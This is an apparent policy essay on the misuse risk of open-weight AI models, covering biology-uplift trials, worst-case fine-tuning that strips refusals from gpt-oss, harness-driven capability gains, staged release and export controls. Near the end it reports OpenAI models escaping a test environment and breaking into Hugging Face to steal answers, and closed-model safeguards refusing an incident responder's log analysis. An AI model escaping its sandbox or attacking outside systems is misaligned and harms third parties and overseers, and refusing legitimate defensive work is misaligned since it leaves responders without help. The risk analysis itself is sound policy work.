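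Once a model has hacking skill, that skill spreads more easily than laboratory skill does. Nobody can write out exactly how Kimi K3.1 Pro finds a flaw in a program, but anyone can copy the weights that contain the ability. A technician's bench skill isn't stored in a file that can be copied, and a model can convey only the part of it that fits into words or pictures.

### How much of it a model can convey

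That part may be large. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, for guidance on producing a known virus, and judged the answers accurate. These tests were only conversations, so they show what the models could put into words but not whether a novice could act on it.

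*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects to treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier and estimates how long different laboratory skills take to learn. All three authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
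| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic skills are common. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices but think the simplest route to harm doesn't require it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people must adapt any protocol to the place where they use it. Such adaptation lies towards the slow end of the table.

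Neither side's examples closely match the case in dispute. The Soviet plant was producing a weapon for a state, and a small group might attempt something much simpler. But students doing laboratory work usually have teachers, suppliers and no need to hide.

### Novices on a computer and at the bench

Models clearly help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means many participants did not use them to full effect.

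The main laboratory evidence is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. 77 were randomly assigned access to leading models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

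Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

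So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial still makes a very large effect unlikely. The top of its plausible range, 2.62, is just below the bottom of Zhang's, 2.63, although the two studies measured different things on different tasks.

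Participants' opinions also suggest that some of the work was hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

But some failures that looked like poor technique began with bad advice. In one task, participants could choose their materials and method entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, then used those. Only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last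 attempt. The success rate among people who started the lab work correctly was therefore as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 48 failed, and 31 of those had made a wrong choice before the hands-on work began. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. It is unclear how much the success rate in the hands-on work would rise with better advice.

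The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added during the trial. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers turned off, which is close to what someone can do with a downloaded open model. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and open models are about three months behind closed ones, so someone who downloads an open model in December 2026 can probably get better advice than any participant had.

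METR (2026) says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, so repeating it would be slow and expensive. Smaller studies are easier to run, such as the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared novices using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with novices using only the internet. But a small pilot can't reliably detect a modest benefit.

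### Trained biologists

A model may help people with laboratory experience more than it helps novices. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is sound and the person can carry it out, and a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 60%. A novice who could carry out a sound plan 5% of the time gains 2 percentage points, while a trained biologist who could do so half the time gains 20, although both triple their chances of success. In this example, better weights don't make up for weak technique, because the gain is proportional to the person's skill.

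Anthropic's trials with trained biologists measure only planning. One appears in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have ruined the work.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average number of ruinous errors |
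|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Every plan contained at least two such errors. Anthropic warns that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out. The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, which suggests that a good harness can replace much of what a non-specialist contributes to writing a plan. The groups were small, though, and conditions varied. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps partly because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

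Later models narrowed the gap between general biologists and specialists. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that general biologists using Claude Mythos 5 matched specialists' scores on work that would otherwise have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In September, Anthropic described a defensive exercise in which five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, although the specialists' plans scored slightly higher and the specialists caught some technical problems that the model had missed.

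Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to plan a harmful project with Mythos 5.1. Graders rated the plans as only marginally feasible because they had large gaps in the laboratory and practical details. Across the exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others built on them. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about novices, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and most of the tests involved only a handful of people.

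Reports of worrying real-world use also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. But scientists are much more likely than other people to ask a model detailed questions about biology, so we can't tell from five cases which group poses the greater danger.

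### Tools, services and machines that replace skill

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argued that shortages of materials and equipment might not last, because laboratories were becoming more automated and outsourcing was getting easier. Since then, the design stage has changed most.

Specialised biological models, such as the genome model Evo 2, can predict the effects of a genetic change or propose new sequences. Using them has required expertise in both computing and biology to choose the right tool, prepare the data and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents can increasingly do this work for the user. It cites a RAND study in which agents could already select and operate several such tools on initial tasks. The Forum, an industry body that also helped to fund Active Site's trial, adds that agents may help experts create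 designs that neither the agent nor the tool could produce alone, and may help people rebuild abilities that developers had filtered out.

General models can now do some of the design work too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding to all five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound. Finding out whether a design works still takes a laboratory, which at that rate would have to make and test about nine designs for each one that bound. A protein that binds to its target is also still a long way from a finished medicine, let alone a weapon.

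Someone without a laboratory might hire one. Contract laboratories do experiments for customers, and cloud laboratories let customers order work that is mostly done by machines. The customer can then use both the equipment and the staff's tacit knowledge. In Teece's terms, the customer rents an asset they would otherwise have to build. However, the laboratory's owner can inspect the order and refuse it.

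*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. The person making the request may need little skill, but people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished the supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals.

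AutoDNA moves skill from a person into a machine, much as training can move a harness's procedures into the weights. Others can copy its software but would still have to build and supply the laboratory. The system tests its instrument commands in a simulation before running them, which can catch mistakes in how it carries out an experiment. Turner points out that whether anyone should do the experiment requires a separate assessment.

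### How far the lack of a laboratory would hold someone back

A university biology department can buy much laboratory equipment, such as an incubator, without attracting attention, but someone working alone may have to explain why they want it. Some dangerous materials have few innocent uses for anyone. In hacking, by contrast, an ordinary coding harness and a rented server are enough for much of the work, and neither reveals what the user intends.

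Suppliers can also withhold physical goods more effectively than anyone can withhold a harness, because a buyer can't post copies of a sample or a machine online, and supplies run out. DNA companies can check what customers order. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls slow covert programmes even when they don't stop them, because buyers have to piece together equipment from several sources and then make it work together. But nobody can take back skills that people have already learned.

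Publishing weights makes more difference to what anyone can withhold at the knowledge stage than at any other. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce that distinction. Filtering the training data might keep some knowledge out of the weights, but an agent with a good search tool could restore part of it.

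A model can replace some of the specialist knowledge a project needs, and a hired biologist or a contract laboratory can replace some of the bench skill. More computing power can't replace a missing material, though it can often make up for a weaker model in hacking. Forecasters seem to expect obstacles other than skill to offset much of any gain in skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. The original trial can't test this, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

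A failed attempt wastes much more time in biology than in hacking. Active Site's participants together spent roughly 2,500 hours in the laboratory for each person who completed the central tasks. A hacker with an agent might make up for a low success rate by making a hundred attempts in a day, but few people could repeat weeks of laboratory work even three times without running short of money or supplies.

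Each attempt also gives others more time to notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the Iraqi and Soviet programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo suspended work, moved equipment and in some cases destroyed part of what they had made because of the threat of an inspection or police activity. By contrast, when ARTEX's developer withdrew its code in October, attackers kept using the copies they had.

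## Judging a release before the tools around it exist

Copies of a model's weights are as hard to withdraw as copies of ARTEX, so a developer has to judge the risk before releasing them. The released weights stay the same while the things people use with them improve. GLM-5.1, for example, gained 15.3 points on CyberGym in Tencent's harness. Prices also fall, people collect better training data, and new agent frameworks appear. A test on release day measures the model only with the tools, data and computing power the testers have that day.

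A model's misuse uplift can rise after release if new tools complement it, even though the weights are the same, and can fall if something replaces it, most importantly a better open model. Once people can download a better model, the older one adds little for anyone who can afford to run the newer one. A developer therefore has to allow for later improvements mainly until others release something as good, which may take only months. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one look less important.

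### OpenAI's worst-case study

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make it more dangerous before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the model using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

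They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version to do better at biology with a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser. They compared these versions with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

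The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than the other open models, but on most tests at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training. In further tests by SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though part of the training was for that task.

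The hacking version improved much less. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it stayed behind o3. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, making mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests. METR (2025) reviewed the methods from outside and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

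### How far the results reach

The harnesses in the study were simple. Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers got better results with harnesses that track progress and divide the work among several agents. This matters most for hacking, because a good harness can reduce the kinds of failure seen in the study. The team tried a few other methods, including having the model choose among several possible next actions, but none added more than four percentage points. Mavrin found a mismatch between gpt-oss and other people's harnesses, but this probably doesn't explain the weak results, since OpenAI knew which tools it had trained the model to use.

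gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code in private, but so many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. If the cost of running the model later fell to a third, 367 attempts would cost as much as about 122 did at release, and more people could afford to use the same weights this way.

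Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same training or tools as gpt-oss, which probably exaggerated its lead. This strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk. But open models as a group were probably more capable than the scores suggested, so the study is weaker evidence about the total danger.

Both Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. Open models improved quickly after gpt-oss. About a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox. These were different tests, but the results show how soon a conclusion about what open models in general are able to do can go out of date.

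### Compute-equivalent gain

To allow for later improvements, a developer needs some idea of how large they could be. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning. They compared them by *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have to spend on the original training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

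compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

One example is LATS, a harness that explores several possible solutions and learns from failed ones. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3.5, so a model without LATS would have needed more than ten times GPT-3.5's training compute to match the result. LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute.

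Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues could measure had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But individual estimates can be very uncertain. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier harness. Davidson and colleagues assumed that ten times more training compute would add 15 points, which gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If it added 20 points instead, the gain would be about 90.

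The measure also fails for many agent tasks. A model can't run commands on a computer without a harness, however much it is trained, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one harness with another in such cases.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a test of dangerous abilities gives only a lower bound on what people will later get from the model. They therefore propose a *safety buffer*, in which protective measures begin at a lower level of ability than the one that would cause concern. They credit the idea to Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a dangerous task as passed if a model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. They add that a developer who monitors how people use a model and can step in may need a smaller buffer. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use or step in this way.

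Newer work offers little help in deciding how large the buffer should be. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* found that the data were insufficient and recommended experiments on dangerous abilities themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains experimentally, but for changes to model training, not for harnesses.

One way to measure a harness's value is to find which later model it lets an older one match. GLM-5.1 in Tencent's harness came within half a point of GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym, so the harness raised the score on that test about as much as two later releases did. It may have helped much less with building exploits, where GLM-5.3 improved most over its predecessor.

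### An improvement for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a hacking agent could improve without expert help or a stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. Its success rate started at 58% on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Eight hours of computing on a single graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, raised the rate to above 81%.

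Part of the gain came from allowing several attempts per puzzle in the best result, when the starting figure allowed only one. The agent improved more when it could restart from the same position than when it had only one chance, as it might on a defended network.

Wallace and colleagues spent far more on gpt-oss and got almost no improvement in hacking. But their puzzles were harder, gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, and their scoring already allowed 12 attempts. The buffer a developer needs therefore depends partly on how much of the possible improvement the release-day test already captures.

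### Three ways to set the margin

A developer can test the model in the *strongest known harness*. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers takes roughly this approach, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. Companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include better harnesses, tools and fine-tuning, and must match what likely misusers could do. The advantage is a measured score, but the test can't include a harness that nobody has built yet.

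A *forecast of later improvement* can allow for gains from tools built after release. Suppose Z.ai had considered a CyberGym score of 80% too dangerous to release. A 10-point safety margin would have allowed the release of any model below 70%, including GLM-5.1 at 68.7%, which Tencent's harness would have raised to 84.0%. A 15-point margin would have blocked GLM-5.1, but also models that no harness would ever have raised above 80%. Without better data on how much harnesses add, the choice between 10 and 15 points is largely a guess.

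The third approach is to specify who the attackers are and what resources they have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project, examined the safety policies of 12 AI developers. This is not the Zhang who wrote the novice study. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "well-resourced" attackers, and several described none. DeepSeek and other major open-weight developers had largely published nothing of the kind.

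Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, each with defined levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Applying the money levels to costs from experiments on hacking and on gpt-oss shows how much the choice of attacker matters.

| Work | Approximate cost | Zhang's level for money |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the agent tested by Wei and colleagues | Less than $36 | Minimal (under $1,000) |
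| One long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 | $46 | Minimal |
| One working attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 | $1,000 | Low ($1,000 to $50,000) |
| All the research behind the Firefox attacks | More than $100,000 | Moderate ($50,000 to $1 million) |
| Computing budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker | At least $1 million | High ($1 million to $10 million) |

An attacker with $5,000 could pay for several of the final Firefox attacks but not for the research that made them possible. A developer assessing a release against this attacker would have to judge whether someone else might do that research and share it. Specifying the attacker's time and money also helps testers decide whether to count success within five attempts or within a hundred.

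*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, combines elements of all three approaches. It recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, and setting a lower danger threshold than for a closed model. The threshold should also depend on who might misuse the model, where people will use it and how well society could withstand the harm. But the framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

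They also recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the training, the architecture, the model's ability to use tools or the form of release. After publication, developers can use new tests to warn defenders and inform the next release, but they can't take back the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore favour releasing some models in stages. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then offered the model through its API, and published the weights last. The delay gives a developer some time to see what people build around the model while it can still withhold the weights.

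Tse and colleagues consider a simplified evaluation enough for releases well below the level of leading closed models. This saves effort on models that pose little danger, but it could miss a model like GLM-5.1, whose performance on one test rose sharply with a better harness.

### Whether worst-case tests assume too much

Worst-case testing may assume resources that real attackers don't have. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's training software and specialists, although the High level in biology concerns help for novices. They acknowledge that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice would also lack laboratory skill, and in Active Site's trial, access to leading models did not increase the number of people who completed the central tasks. A developer who looked only at the worst case might withhold a useful model because of harm that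 hardly anyone could cause.

Tse and colleagues reply that not every attacker has to do the difficult work, because a professional team can retrain a model and publish it for ordinary users to download. If the retraining cost $1 million and 10,000 people used the new version, that would be $100 per user. Harnesses spread the same way, since nobody who downloaded ARTEX had to know how to write it.

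This reply is strong for anything people can copy, but somebody still has to choose to share it. A group that had spent $1 million on a better hacking model might prefer to keep it private. The reply also doesn't apply to a laboratory, a stock of materials or the skill of an experienced technician.

Evaluators can therefore reasonably assume that an attacker will have the best model modifications, data and harnesses that others are likely to publish, but only realistic amounts of everything else. For hacking, this comes close to the worst case, because most of what an attacker needs is software or rented computing power. For biology, it means testing a retrained model with good search tools, used by people with ordinary laboratory skills. Such a trial takes far longer than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for METR's recommendations. A developer who wants the results before a release would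 probably have to run the trial with an earlier model and estimate how much the new one adds.

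## Which layers governance can reach

Once a developer has tested a model, it has to decide what to do about the result. It can keep the weights private, or it can publish them and rely on somebody controlling another thing that a misuser needs. The case for publishing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a misuser gains from published weights depends on complements such as a harness, computing power or a laboratory.
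2. At least one of those complements is easier to control than the weights.
3. Governments and companies should therefore control that complement and leave the weights alone.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a related argument about AI policy in general. It holds that governments think too much about denying chips to rivals and too little about cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring, the points where AI systems reach the outside world.

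Open models do depend on complements. In Iozzo's experiment, three that had failed on compiled software succeeded with a better harness. But the harness depends on the model too. In the ten-step example, an attacker with the 0.7 model and the harness finishes 38.9% of tasks. This falls to 2.8% without the harness, and to 5.6% with the harness but only the 0.5 model. Removing either the harness or the better model would stop most of the harm, so the choice depends on how many attackers each control would reach. If a rule on harnesses kept them from one attacker in ten, the average success rate would fall by 3.6 percentage points. It would fall by 30 points if withholding the better model kept that model from nine in ten.

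How easy the weights are to control depends on whether they have been released. Before release, one company holds them and can keep them from almost everyone by not publishing them. Afterwards, nobody can get them back. Other layers therefore usually become easier to control than the weights only once the weights are published. Khawam (2026) draws a similar line in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control when they publish and that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

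The argument therefore supports controlling other layers once a dangerous model is public, but it does little to justify publishing one. It gets stronger if a rival is about to release an equally capable model, because withholding the weights then only delays access.

### Weights before and after publication

A developer can take down a model's download page, but people who already have the files can share them by other means. NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Takedown requests are more likely to work on large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests could therefore be more effective against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a home computer.

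AISI thinks that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and suggests offering a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner. Ordinary users might well switch, but an attacker who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. During the delay, it would test the model with selected security partners and strengthen safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

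*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by comparison, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. Z.ai's two-week delay would lengthen a three-month lag between closed and open models by about 15%. The delay helps only if defenders use it to find and fix flaws, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. Z.ai also set the length of the delay before the testing was over, which suggests it expected to release the model regardless of what its partners found.

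In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system in which a developer would open a model further only after a rigorous assessment had shown that the developer could manage the risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. They also warn that under voluntary restraint, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

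The best guess of AISI's technical staff is that the most important precautions include curating the training data and giving outside auditors full access to the model before release, including the chance to try modifying it. They also saw some value in shipping filters with the weights to protect against accidents and unskilled misusers.

Restricting weights affects everyone who would have used the model. Researchers can't study it, and companies can't adapt it or use it while keeping their data on their own machines. Attackers can get around the restriction by stealing the weights, using a closed model through a hijacked account, or waiting for another developer to release a similar model.

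### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some duties, mainly technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

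Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, by the usual estimate, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Several large open models were trained on more than that. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

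Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so someone could remove a large model's safeguards and publish the result without coming near the threshold.

American policy has mostly dealt with closed models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not control open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It has not enforced the rule since, but had not formally removed it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025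 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In August 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios publicly opposed export controls on open weights, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports.

The government then took a much harder line on two closed models. On 2 June 2026, the president signed an order asking developers to give officials up to 30 days to assess leading models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the licence requirement unprecedented.

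The order also hurt defenders, including the National Security Agency, America's main electronic intelligence agency, which lost access according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Two weeks later, the department let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5. It then moved to lift the controls altogether, while Chinese open models were starting to show similar hacking ability. The order shut down two closed models worldwide, but no such order could have switched off the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

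The voluntary testing framework that officials showed companies in August also exempted American open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage as unclear.

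Congress may go further. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. Any licensing system for weights may also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in free-speech protections regardless.

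A bigger practical problem is that most of the strongest open models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The US government can't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing. It is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The rule might reduce legitimate use, but criminals would not comply with it.

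Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models of its own, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour to encourage American developers. Both ideas would give law-abiding users an alternative, but attackers could still choose whichever model was most capable and had the fewest safeguards. Export controls on American open models would do even less to limit that choice. According to an analysis in Just Security, they would end open access by forcing developers to vet everyone who wanted a copy, and would hardly affect misuse at home.

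The Chinese government has the most direct power over these companies. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

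### Defenders who rely on open models

The best-known case for open weights as a defensive tool comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems and stole credentials. Willison (2026) describes the response in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then used the company's own copy of GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs.

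Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with most refusals turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Willison thinks restrictions on closed models may be making everyone less safe, since attackers can use open models without those limits.

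The case is good evidence that refusals can harm a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable weights, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough to read the logs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak also give approved organisations access to stronger hacking models, so a defender in one of these programmes might not have needed GLM-5.2. However, approval has to come before the emergency. Approved users can also lose access overnight, as the June order had just shown, whereas nobody could have cut off Hugging Face's private copy of GLM-5.2.

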